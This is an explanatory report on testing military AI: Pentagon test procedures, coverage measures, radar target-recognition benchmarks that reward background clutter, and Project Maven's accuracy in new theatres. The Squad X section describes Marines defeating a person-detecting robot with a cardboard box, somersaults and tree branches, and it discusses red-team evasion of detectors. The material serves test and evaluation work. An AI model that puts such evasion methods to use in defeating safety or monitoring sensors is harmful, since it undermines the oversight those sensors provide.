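The ban on shared cases also allows near-duplicates to appear in both the training and test data. Two video frames taken a second apart are separate cases, but they show almost the same scene. If the developer trains the model on one and the testers score it on the other, the result will partly reflect memory of the scene. Testers can reduce this effect by dividing the data by place, date and sortie instead of by individual image.

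The independent set is supposed to grow over time to cover more of the conditions in which the system will operate. New cases help replace those the developer has learned about from test reports, but they also make scores harder to compare. If version 1 scored 85% on the old set and version 2 scores 80% on the enlarged one, the drop could mean that the software got worse or that the test got harder. Testers have to run both versions on the same cases to find out.

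### From the test plan to the field

Much of the procedure takes place before field tests begin. Testers assess the risks to users and to the mission, and use the assessment to decide how much testing the system needs. They also advise on the purchase contract, which should give the government access to the developer's training data, the trained model and the methods behind it. If the contract doesn't secure access to this proprietary material, the government may not get it later.

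The test strategy must include a data card and a model card, short documents that record where the data came from, how the model performed in various conditions and what its limits are. It must also explain how testers will build and maintain the test datasets, and how they will use simulation for rare or dangerous conditions. A more detailed test plan has to separate real data from synthetic data and record when developers retrain the model, including during the trial. Training a model twice, even on the same data, can produce two different models, as the manual points out, so a test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to the method used to train it.

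Testers may examine the model on its own, but they must also test it as part of the whole system. For the drone, this means running the detector on the aircraft's computer. Engineers often compress a model to fit small hardware, and the compressed version may miss vehicles that the original found.

Testers must also evaluate whether the soldiers who use the system can predict what it will do, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. A classifier may give no warning when an input is unfamiliar, which leaves the operator as the main safeguard. Testers could play ten minutes of foggy video during an exercise and measure how long the crew keeps relying on the marks on the screen.

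Testing continues after the system enters service. The programme needs a plan for monitoring it, criteria for retesting it, and a way to detect gradual changes in the inputs (data drift). Testers also have to support safeguards such as reverting to an earlier version of the software if performance falls.

Some evidence suggests that military projects do not always plan for monitoring after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a public radio report, describes how the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal agencies, surveyed 10 officials working on 10 military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The Pentagon division that helps teach its responsible AI guidelines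 had filled only three of 10 authorised posts by February 2026.

The GAO compared the projects with a 2021 memorandum on responsible AI rather than the manual, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is. Still, the manual puts the monitoring plan in the test strategy, so officials on a project that had completed its strategy ought to know the answer.

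### Two measures of an adequate test

Testers must define criteria for judging whether a test is adequate, and the manual suggests two kinds of measure. One is how far the test data differ from the training data. For example, testers could compare the brightness, camera angle and background of the pictures in each set. They have both sets, so they can calculate the difference without knowing where the army will fight.

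A test set that closely resembles the training data shows little about how a system will perform in new conditions, but a very different test set is not necessarily relevant. If the developer trained the detector on pictures from the desert, pictures from the Arctic would be very different, but testing on them would show little about how well the detector would work for an army in the jungle.

The second kind of measure is how closely the test data match the operational environment, including whether features that occur together in the environment also occur together in the data. This directly addresses the gap between the test and deployment populations, but it requires testers to know the environment, and they often don't, for the same reasons that operational inputs are hard to list in advance.

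The manual proposes building the independent test dataset from existing scenarios, such as defence planning scenarios, which describe wars the United States might have to fight. Comparing the data with a scenario is practical, but it shows only how well the test matches what planners expect. If they expect a war on open plains and the army instead fights in a city, a test could meet all its adequacy criteria and still poorly predict how the system performs in service.

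The manual gives no formula or pass mark for either measure, so two test teams could call very different tests adequate. Leaving them out is reasonable while nobody knows how close a match needs to be. The think tank CNAS (2025) favours revising measures repeatedly, as commercial AI developers do, because technical scores may not correlate directly with operational performance.

### Counting pairs of conditions

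Testers can compare test data with an environment by counting combinations of conditions. The manual lists combinatorial testing among the methods they can use, and defines it as a technique for systematically testing the interactions between a system's inputs. Erin Lanus, Laura Freeman, Richard Kuhn and colleagues have developed combinatorial measures for machine learning. Freeman was a senior adviser to the operational test office in November 2024, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024). Her role may help to explain why the manual refers to interactions between features.

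Three factors with two values each, such as terrain (desert or forest), light (day or night) and weather (clear or snow), make eight full combinations and 12 pairs of values. Testers might fly in the desert on a clear day, in the desert on a clear night and in the forest on a clear day. Each sortie contains three pairs, but two of the nine are repeats, so the three sorties cover seven of the 12.

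| Factors | Pairs tested | Pairs not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain and light | desert–day, desert–night, forest–day | forest–night |
| Terrain and weather | desert–clear, forest–clear | desert–snow, forest–snow |
| Light and weather | day–clear, night–clear | day–snow, night–snow |

The test has a combinatorial coverage of 7/12, or 58%. Now suppose the army uses the drone only in snowy forest, by day and by night. Service contains five pairs: forest–day, forest–night, forest–snow, day–snow and night–snow. Only forest–day appeared in the test. If T is the set of pairs in the test and S is the set in service, the set-difference coverage is the share of service pairs that the test lacks:

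|S \ T| / |S| = 4/5 = 80%.

Six of the seven pairs the test covers never occur in service, so the 58% figure overstates how complete the test is. Set-difference coverage also helps testers choose the next test flight. A flight over snowy forest at night would add three of the four missing pairs, and one over the same terrain by day would add the fourth.

The calculation needs less information than reweighting a score does, because testers have to know which conditions will occur but not how often. Testers can also use the calculation for the manual's first kind of measure by comparing the pairs in the test data with those in the training data.

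Counting pairs keeps the number of tests manageable. The 59,049 combinations of ten conditions at three levels contain only 405 distinct pairs, and fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can cover them all. In the smaller example, four sorties cover all 12 pairs: desert–day–clear, desert–night–snow, forest–day–snow and forest–night–clear. But none of these sorties is over snowy forest at night. If the detector works under any two of those conditions but fails when all three coincide, the testers will miss the failure even though they covered every pair. They can count triples instead, but that requires more sorties.

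Coverage also doesn't measure performance. In the drone trial, forest at night would count as covered after the single sortie on which the program found only 45% of the vehicles. A condition counts as covered whether it appears in one picture or ten thousand.

The most serious limit of set-difference coverage is that it includes only the factors someone has named. Suppose the testers fly all eight combinations of terrain, light and weather, so the measure for service in snowy forest falls to zero. Every vehicle in the test is in plain view, but in service the enemy camouflages all of its vehicles. The measure stays at zero until someone adds camouflage as a factor. Service then contains nine pairs, four of which are missing from the test, and the measure rises to 44% even though the test and the service conditions are the same as before.

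With a learned system, the missing factor might be one that testers are unlikely to think of, such as the gravel under the vehicles. The choice of levels can also hide differences, since "night" might cover both a full moon over snow and an overcast sky.

Two other methods in the manual can help testers look for missing factors. Fuzz testing feeds a system random and unexpected inputs. Differential testing compares the outputs of similar programs and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. If two detectors disagree about many pictures from one valley, testers can investigate what is unusual about the valley before they know which detector is right. But two detectors trained on the same pictures may make the same mistake, which differential testing would not reveal.

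### Guidance on how to do it

The manual leaves much of the detail to other documents. It makes the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) responsible for issuing methods and best practices for testing AI. In 2024, that office produced a framework for test strategies and separate guidance on AI testing. The Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to a copy of the announcement on the trade site Soldier Systems (*Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

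According to slides from the Pentagon information centre CSIAC (2025), Pentagon manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it. The two 2025 guidebooks cover developmental testing. The Department of Defense's February guidebook on AI-enabled systems calls for testers to join a project early and covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software has a particular property. A proof could cover the rule that sends the drone home, but it would be hard to apply one to the vehicle detector because nobody can write a complete mathematical description of what lorries look like.

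The February guidebook also connects test results to the concept of employment, the plan for how a unit will use the system. If an early test shows that the detector works badly at night, planners can assign it to daytime patrols and operational testers can concentrate on those. The tests then help define the operating envelope, rather than only checking one written beforehand. This is a sensible way to deal with unknown inputs, provided that commanders keep to the plan even when they need the drone at night.

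In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) added a guidebook on developmental tests of autonomous systems, which covers the department's directive on autonomy in weapons. Neither guidebook makes exhaustive testing possible. On its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the department's developmental test office acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

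Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed two invented projects, an AI program that recommended targets and a conventional flight planner, through the planning phase of the Pentagon's process for buying software. For each project, they judged whether official documents gave explicit, partial or no usable guidance on matters such as data, testing and updates. The guidance was weak or missing on managing training data, tracing versions of a model, deciding when to retrain it and handling a decline in performance. Much of the AI-specific material was in supplementary documents, including the AI office's 2024 guidance, which a programme office has to find before it can follow them.

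Their list of the principal documents, compiled in November 2025, omits Manual 5000.101, which has provisions on data plans, model versions and drift, so their verdict on Pentagon guidance as a whole is probably too harsh. But the omission supports their complaint that the guidance is scattered. Two researchers searched the official collections and still left out the main manual on operational tests of AI, and a busy programme office could do the same.

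### Changes since 2024

The manual was still in force and unchanged in the summer of 2026. In July, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), showed it with its original date and no change number. As of June, the DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no replacement for the parent instruction. The manual had therefore excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning for at least 19 months.

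The manual will probably be revised. In March 2026 the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), which had lost staff to Pentagon cuts the year before, said in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it would work with others to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), since updated to cover the Pentagon's response, reports that the Pentagon plans to revise its department-wide policies on testing weapons by the end of 2026. The Army and Navy expect to finish most of their own revisions a year later.

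The operational test office also wants to reduce, or even eliminate, the traditional separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Combined tests could give operational testers more data and help them find problems earlier. But they would also make it easier for developers to see the cases that the manual tells testers to hide from them. A combined test can still include an independent test dataset, but only if someone other than the developer controls it and the developer receives the scores but not the cases.

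## Target recognition outside its training data: radar images and disguised Marines

MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public collection of radar images of military vehicles, is one of the test sets developers know best. The U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental technology, paid for it in the 1990s. More than half of all studies of target recognition in this type of radar image still use it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a larger collection to replace it. The best programs now identify about 99% of the vehicles in the MSTAR test images, but a program can identify 73% even when the vehicles are blacked out.

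### Ten vehicles on a grass field

MSTAR's images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A moving aircraft sends out microwave pulses, and a computer combines the echoes into a picture of the ground. SAR works at night and through cloud, and metal objects appear bright in the images. The MSTAR radar had a resolution of one foot and viewed the vehicles from every compass direction, according to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023).

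The standard test uses ten types of vehicle, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and a bulldozer. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images. The radar's depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal it looks, is 17° in the training images and 15° in the test images. On flat ground, a vehicle of height h casts a radar shadow of length h/tan(depression angle), so a vehicle 2.5 metres high has a shadow 8.2 metres long in the training images and 9.3 metres long in the test images.

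Little else differs between the training and test images, which show the same individual vehicles, down to the serial number. Liu and colleagues add that most of the public images come from a single grassy location, with the vehicle in the centre.

The test also never requires a program to answer "none of these". MSTAR includes a decoy object, but the vast majority of studies leave it out, according to the survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020). A score of 99% therefore measures only how well a program tells ten known vehicles apart, not how often it would mistake farm machinery, wrecks or an eleventh type of vehicle for one of them.

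Keydel, Lee and Moore, researchers in the programme, wanted harder tests and described "extended operating conditions" that they designed to reflect real battlefields. These tests use larger changes in viewing angle, move parts such as a turret, or substitute a different variant of the vehicle. The researchers warned that software matching new images against measured examples can handle only the conditions in those examples.

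### Recognising vehicles from the ground around them

Radar engineers call the echoes from grass, soil and trees clutter. Shaya credits Schumacher and co-authors with discovering, in papers from 2004 and 2005, that clutter inflates MSTAR scores. They found that several recognition methods did well by exploiting identical clutter in the training and test images. Shaya also lists later experiments, including one in which Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone. It identified more than 40% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Belloni and colleagues took a trained classifier that scored 98% and erased the clutter from its test images, which cut the score to 33%. Erasing the vehicle instead cut it to 27%. When Geng and colleagues replaced the clutter in the test images with different clutter, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60%.

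Shaya repeated the work with a modern network pretrained on ordinary photographs, training it three times from different random starts. The images measure 128 by 128 pixels. When Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels in both the training and test images, leaving only a border 16 pixels wide, the network still scored 73.3%. With only the central 64 by 64 pixels visible, it scored 98.5%.

The two figures add up to more than 100% because the vehicle and the background are each enough for a good score by themselves. The ordinary test therefore cannot reveal which one a program uses. Belloni's experiment comes closer to measuring what a finished program depends on, but a picture with a blacked-out area is unlike anything the classifier had learned from, and that may explain some of the fall to 33%. Geng's swapped backgrounds avoid that problem because the result still looks like a radar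 image, and they imitate what happens when a force moves to a new place.

Nobody has fully explained why the clutter differs from one type of vehicle to another. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) identifies one clue, the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's, which follows similar curves in the training and test images. When the researchers removed this clue, large networks still overfitted to the clutter. Shaya notes that details of the collection that might answer the question are not public.

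### A newer collection with five scenes

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, designed ATRNet-STAR to avoid these faults. Between April 2023 and October 2024, they used radar on a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, a sandstone area and an area of bare soil, at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. They also placed the vehicles off-centre in the images. The paper reports 194,324 images, though Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

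Shaya ran the blackout experiments on two official versions of the test. One divides the images at random into training and test sets. The other trains the network on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tests it on the three cluttered ones.

| What the network sees | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, random division | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
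| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Splitting the collection at random into training and test sets lets a model use the background to recognise targets, as in MSTAR, even though this collection is far more varied. It also puts pictures of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions in both sets, which is the near-duplicate problem that the Pentagon's manual does not resolve. More variety in a collection does not help a tester much if the test pictures come from the same places as the training pictures.

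The network scored 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes, but its accuracy fell by 74 percentage points on new scenes. The background misleads the network on new scenes, and removing it recovered 8 of those points. This result only partly measures the interference that Liu and colleagues suspected, although Shaya says that it measures it directly.

Several other changes could account for the rest. The square that Shaya kept is 80 pixels wide, while the typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the "vehicle only" picture is still ground. Buildings and trees in the cluttered scenes hide parts of some vehicles and add echoes on top of others. The drone also photographed the city from directions 5° apart and the training scenes from directions 30° apart, so the city test includes unfamiliar views. Those views probably matter little, because the network did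 almost as badly in the factory (23.9%) as in the city (22.2%), and the factory was photographed from directions 30° apart, like the training scenes.

Training a network on more radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from a big collection of data before developers adapt it to a particular task. It learned from about 180,000 radar images. It matched Shaya's other network on ordinary MSTAR images but scored 79.2% on images with the vehicle removed, compared with 73.3% for the other network. On new scenes it scored 16.8%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, SARATR-X scored slightly higher on new scenes than a network of the other type, 19.5% to 16.5%, though both scores are far too low for military use. The ranking therefore depends on how the developer trains the networks.

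Testers can run the blackout experiment without knowing where the army will fight. It takes one additional training run, which is another reason to secure the training data in the contract. A high score on the background alone shows that the main score may not hold in a new location. A low score is weaker evidence that it will hold, because the network could still fail there for any of the other reasons.

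### Viewing angles and gaps in the library

The two-degree change in the MSTAR test is much smaller than the changes a force could expect in service, where an aircraft's height and distance depend on the enemy's air defences. To measure the effect of larger changes, Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four depression angles and tested each network on the remaining angles. Each network's training set had 230 images per type of vehicle, so networks trained on more angles had fewer images from each angle.

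Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89% at that angle. Accuracy also varied widely for the same 15° gap. A network trained at 30° scored 71% at 45°, but one trained at 45° scored only 42% at 60°. An operating envelope that allowed use up to 15° from the training angle would therefore be too permissive at steep angles.

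Shaya suggests that shadows and other features of the image change fastest at steep angles. But shadows change more slowly at steep angles. The shadow of a vehicle 2.5 metres high shortens by 5 metres between 15° and 30°, but by only about 1 metre between 45° and 60°. Layover, the displacement of a vehicle's upper parts towards the radar, grows faster at steep angles and fits the results better. Shaya did not test either explanation.

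Shaya also concludes that adding training angles does not help when the number of images is fixed. This is correct for a given distance to the nearest training angle, but adding angles can help an army that does not know which angles it will face. The network trained only at 30° scored 88% there and 30% at 60°. The network trained on the same number of images, divided among 15°, 30° and 60°, averaged 71% at those angles and scored 67% at 45°, the one angle it had not seen. Spreading the images sacrifices some accuracy at the expected angle to avoid a large drop at an unexpected one. Equal groups were a similar hedge for the drone testers who did not know their mix.

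Real reference libraries usually cover some vehicle types at more angles than others. Shaya imitated this by training a network on all 40 types at 15° but only 30 of them at 60°, then testing it at 60°. It identified 68.6% of vehicles of the types it had seen at that angle and 9.0% of the others. The same kind of network had scored 22.4% when trained without any 60° images. If all types were equally common, adding 60° images for three-quarters of them would have raised overall accuracy from 22% to about 54% but made the remaining types harder to recognise than before.

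The network had apparently learned to assign pictures taken from 60° to the 30 vehicle types it had seen from that angle. It labeled 89.5% of the pictures of types it had not seen from that angle as one of those 30, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. If the missing types are an enemy's newest vehicles, which are the hardest to photograph in advance, the network will tend to report them as older ones.

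Shaya proposes a simple safeguard in which software compares the aircraft's viewing angle, which is always known, with the angles in the image library and passes the picture to an analyst when the gap is large. The check has to cover every vehicle that might be present, not just the one the program names, because a wrong answer will usually be a vehicle with plenty of images at that angle. A system can monitor this boundary of its operating envelope without having to recognise unfamiliar pictures, but it has no equivalent reading for a new kind of background or an unknown variant of a tank.

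### Training on simulated images

Radar flights are expensive, and armies often have no images of the vehicles they most want to recognise, so developers simulate the images. The SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) dataset, which the Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019, lets them check how well this works. Each of its 1,345 pairs of images has a real and a simulated view of the same type of vehicle from the same angle. In one test, *IRASNet* (2024) trains a program on simulated images at depression angles of 14° to 16°, then checks whether it can identify vehicles in real images at 17°.

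Researchers have reached almost 95% on SAMPLE's real images after training only on simulated ones. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) say they think the test is too easy. SAMPLE covers only compass directions from 10° to 80°, which leaves out views from directly in front, behind or to the side. Its creators also worked hard to match their computer models to the exact vehicles in the real images, and an army rarely has that much information about an enemy's tanks. The task is harder in one respect, because the simulated vehicles, as *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) points out, stand on a uniform rough surface that differs noticeably from the real ground.

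Camus's group had already tried a somewhat more realistic version in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022). They used real images with the vehicles slightly off centre, and computer models of the T-72 and BMP-2 that did not match the real vehicles. The best score among the existing methods fell by around 41 points, to 49%. When the researchers shifted the training images at random, so that the programs trained on off-centre vehicles too, the best score was 66%. A good part of the original fall therefore came from the vehicle's position in the frame, and the experiment does not show how much a different variant of a tank would lower the score on its own.

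For the 2026 paper, which has co-authors from the French defence ministry, the group moved further from ideal conditions. They took one ready-made 3D model of each MSTAR vehicle from the internet, gave it generic materials and did not adjust it to fit the test images. During training they varied image sharpness, clutter, sensor noise and vehicle position. The program identified 86% of the vehicles in real MSTAR images, compared with 71% for an earlier method that also learned only from simulated images.

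They then simulated each view with 30 different ground surfaces, making 648,000 images, and the score rose to 87%. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beneath it, so rougher ground changes the vehicle's echo. Training without this variety could lower the score by more than 4 percentage points. Cutting away the background does not remove the ground's effect on the vehicle's echo, which helps explain why doing so recovered so little in Shaya's experiment.

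The 87% result is good evidence that simulated images can largely replace real ones in training. Like other MSTAR results, it is weaker evidence of how a system would perform in a future war, because the real images show ten vehicles in the open at one grassy site, and researchers have been adjusting their methods to those images for more than 25 years. A better test would use vehicles and a site that the group had never seen, while someone outside the group kept the correct labels.

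### British trials with real sensors

According to the trade site Army Technology, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) collected new data by driving tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and armoured personnel carriers in five areas of a trial range on Salisbury Plain, in southern England, while companies including Thales, MBDA and Lockheed Martin recorded them with many kinds of sensor. The Ministry of Defence is using the recordings to develop target-recognition programs.

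Five areas are better than MSTAR's one field. Testers could train a program on four of them, score it on the fifth and repeat this for each area, to see how much accuracy falls at a new site nearby. But the five areas are all on one range, so they share a climate and probably much of their soil and vegetation. Accuracy would most likely fall further in another country. The drivers were also cooperative, whereas an enemy crew would park under trees, drape the vehicle in netting and keep its engine cold.

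The companies kept access to the data so that they could train their own programs. This is a reasonable way to share an expensive trial, but the recordings can't then be used to independently test those companies' programs. Testers would need to withhold the recordings from one area or fly again to collect new ones.

A larger British trial took place at Portland Harbour. ASDNews' *Largest Ever UK Defence AI Trial Conducted Across Land, Sea and Air*, a May 2025 copy of a Ministry of Defence press release, reports that about 200 scientists, service personnel, industry representatives and foreign partners took part. Over five days they made visual, infrared and radar recordings from ships, ground vehicles and aircraft with and without crews, in scenarios based on real missions. Recording one scene with several sensors lets testers check whether the sensors fail together.

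The release gives no accuracy figures, and the trial's purpose was to gather data for developing and validating programs. The trial ran for five days at one harbour, in a single stretch of weather. Its images therefore provide little information about how results vary between seasons or coasts, no matter how many the sensors recorded. More looks per sortie barely helped the drone testers for the same reason. A trial of this kind can include an opponent who has studied the system and is trying to defeat it only if the organisers recruit someone to play the part.

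### Eight Marines and a robot

DARPA ran a very small test of this kind in Squad X, a programme that gave infantry squads robots, drones and sensors. Engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people while Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day they put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach and touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree.

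The story comes from Phil Root, the Army officer who managed Squad X. He told it to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, for the book *Four Battlegrounds*, published in February 2023. The earliest public version appears to be an extract that Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, posted on Twitter on 18 January. PC Gamer's *Marines use Metal Gear cardboard box trick to fool AI robot* reprints much of it. Later news reports repeat the same recollection, so they do not corroborate it. Task and Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* adds an interview with Scharre, who warned that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

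A DARPA spokesperson partly confirmed the story in Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), saying that the passage appeared to describe "an early prototype test" and that the system had exceeded expectations in the next experiment, in a far more challenging environment. The agency gave no figures for either. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) covers field tests in the Californian desert but does not mention the traffic circle, and no source gives a date for the traffic circle test.

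The published accounts describe the methods of only five of the eight Marines, and they do not identify the sensor or explain what counted as a detection. They also leave out the most useful comparison, which is how often the system detected a Marine who walked up to it normally that day. Without that comparison, a faulty sensor could also explain why the system missed all eight. Root's explanation, that the system had learned only what walking people look like, is plausible and fits what researchers know about learned systems, but the accounts give too little detail to confirm it.

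### What eight out of eight can support

If the eight attempts were independent, the drone testers' formula for an unbroken run of successes gives a 95% confidence lower limit of 69% for the true evasion rate. But two Marines under one box made a single attempt, and the two who somersaulted may have done so together. Counting each pair once leaves at most six attempts and lowers the limit to 61%. Counting only the three methods the accounts describe lowers it to 37%.

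Even the most cautious of these figures applies only to opponents like those Marines, who had watched the sensor for six days, were not under fire and faced no serious consequences if caught. An infiltrator carrying a heavy pack is unlikely to somersault for 300 metres, but an enemy who had captured one of the robots could practise against it for months and might find a better way to evade detection than using a box.

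The game also tested the detector without the squad it was meant to serve. Scharre observed that a person would easily have seen through the tricks, so a soldier watching the same video might have noticed a box moving across the road. Only a test with a real squad could show whether anyone would be watching, since the purpose of such a sensor is to spare soldiers that work.

### When the opponent chooses the inputs

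An average score assumes that the mix of cases stays the same whatever the system does. Suppose, in an invented example, that a sensor detects 95% of people who walk towards it, 80% of those who crawl and 5% of those under a box. If 90% of the people in the test walk, 9% crawl and 1% use a box, the average detection rate is

0.90 × 95 + 0.09 × 80 + 0.01 × 5 = 93%.

Once opponents learn about the box, they will all want to use one, and detection will fall to 5% with the same sensor. If only half of them find out, it will fall to about 49%.

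Now suppose the developer retrains the sensor until it detects 90% of people under boxes. The average detection rate on the original test rises only from 93% to 94%, but the rate against an opponent who knows the sensor rises from 5% to 80%, because the opponent's best approach is now to crawl.

When a system has opponents, testers should therefore report the detection rate for each method of approach, along with what the method demands of the person using it. The lowest rate matters most if its method demands little. In the drone trial, the rate for any mix of the four conditions could be no lower than the rate in the worst one. Here, an opponent can use a method that wasn't tested, so the detection rate against someone who knows all the system's weaknesses will be at most the lowest tested rate, and may be lower.

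Testers look for those weaknesses with a red team, a group that plays the opponent. A red team needs only one well-recorded success to prove that a weakness exists, as the Marines seem to have done. That success doesn't show how often the weakness will matter in service, which depends partly on how many opponents discover the trick and can use it. Testers can measure how often the trick works by repeating it, and thirty approaches under boxes, on different ground and in different light, would give a fair estimate.

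The significance of a red team's failure to defeat a system depends heavily on who was on the team. Eight Marines working for one afternoon might find no weakness in a system that a laboratory with a stolen copy could defeat in a week. A test report should state how long the team had, what its members knew about the system and how many ideas they tried, including those that failed.

Squad X later tested camouflage more systematically, using drones to look for Marines who wore different uniforms in different surroundings. Root said in AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons* that in some cases the Marines blended into the background. A test like this can produce a detection rate for each uniform in each setting, which is more useful to a planner than a single dramatic failure. However, it covers only disguises that the testers thought of, and they would probably not have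 thought of a cardboard box.

Root wanted the government to own such recordings and lend them to industry for training. Training on them would make the next detector better at finding Marines in those uniforms, but a fair test would need a new red team free to invent its own methods. DARPA did not say in its statement about the next experiment whether the Marines got another try.

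## Project Maven: image recognition carried into new theatres

Unlike the radar classifiers and the Squad X robot, which were experiments, Project Maven gave image recognition to intelligence analysts during a war. The Pentagon started it in April 2017. Its detectors mark objects in drone and satellite images so that people do not have to watch every minute of video. The Pentagon has since taken these detectors from the Middle East to the Philippines and Ukraine, and a larger system built around them helped choose targets in Iran in 2026. Officials and journalists have published a few accuracy figures, mostly without the details a tester would need to interpret them.

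### Eight days in December 2017

The project first fielded its algorithms in early December 2017 at an undisclosed place in the Middle East, where they labelled people, cars and types of building in video from a small ScanEagle drone. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the algorithms were right about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% after just over a week. The team refined them six times in about eight days.

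The developers had trained the algorithms on archived drone video from the Middle East, but even another part of the same region could look different enough to affect their performance. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, gave extra scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals as examples. He wanted the algorithms to be refined for such differences during the first five days of a deployment.

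The improvement was probably real, since analysts were correcting the program's mistakes on local video, but its reported size is harder to trust. The officials did not say how many objects they scored, or whether they kept the scored video separate from the video they used for refinement. The drone may also have filmed easier scenes in the second week. Running the original and final versions on the same withheld local video would have shown how much the program improved.

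It is also unclear what the percentages measure. If analysts checked only the labels on the screen, the 80% figure measures precision, and the program's recall is unknown.

An update can improve results in one place and worsen them in another, so the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) calls for regression testing, a rerun of the old cases, after any retraining in the field. Suppose six updates raise a detector's score at a new base from 60% to 80% but lower its score at the old base from 85% to 70%. A unit that serves both bases should keep both the original and the updated versions. An opponent can also interfere with retraining by placing decoys where the drone will record them.

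Retraining and scoring both depend on human labels. Allen (2017), a defence analyst writing in the month Maven was first fielded, reported that people had labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book about Maven, told The Wire China that military volunteers did some of this work inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. If a tenth of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect detector will score 90%, and a detector that has learned the labellers' usual mistakes could score higher.

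### Jungle, snow and tanks without turrets

Manson said that the algorithms had become good enough in desert conditions, but their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, gives a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan. The objects in the Philippines were different and the background was mostly green, so it is impossible to tell from the two figures how much each change contributed to the drop. Shaya's radar networks had a similar problem when they moved from bare ground to cluttered scenes.

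After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks and could not pick out objects in snow. Manson put the detection scores at 10 to 30%. That range covers a new country, new vehicles and winter weather together, so it does not isolate the effect of snow. She did not say who did the scoring or how many images they used.

The algorithms also could not distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing battle damage. The label "tank" is correct for a wrecked tank, but a commander who relies on it may waste a missile. Testers have to decide whether to score that label as an error.

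The Americans gathered more satellite pictures, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and asked their suppliers to retrain the algorithms. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes calls to Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for overnight improvements. She told The Wire China that scores recovered, but this took time. Both accounts can be true if each round of training took a night and the recovery took several rounds, each with new pictures to collect and label.

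Many pictures of a column of tanks on a road may show very few different scenes. A detector retrained on them could do well on the next day's pictures of the same column and still miss a tank under trees in June. Retraining also can't begin until the enemy has arrived, and a force may need the detector most in the opening days of a war.

The Pentagon has tried to collect data in advance for a possible war over Taiwan. In 2023 it began a large effort to gather pictures of Chinese vessels, and the project later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson reported that accuracy was still lower than anyone wanted. On boats with a single camera, even a drop of spray on the lens could interfere with tracking, a problem that would not show up in satellite pictures of destroyers.

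### Analysts at 84%, Maven at 60%

The best-known comparison of Maven with people comes from 2024 evaluations by the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven 60%, according to War on the Rocks, which calls these the most recent public test data. The news site Nordot credits the comparison to Bloomberg and says the soldiers worked with various types of imagery.

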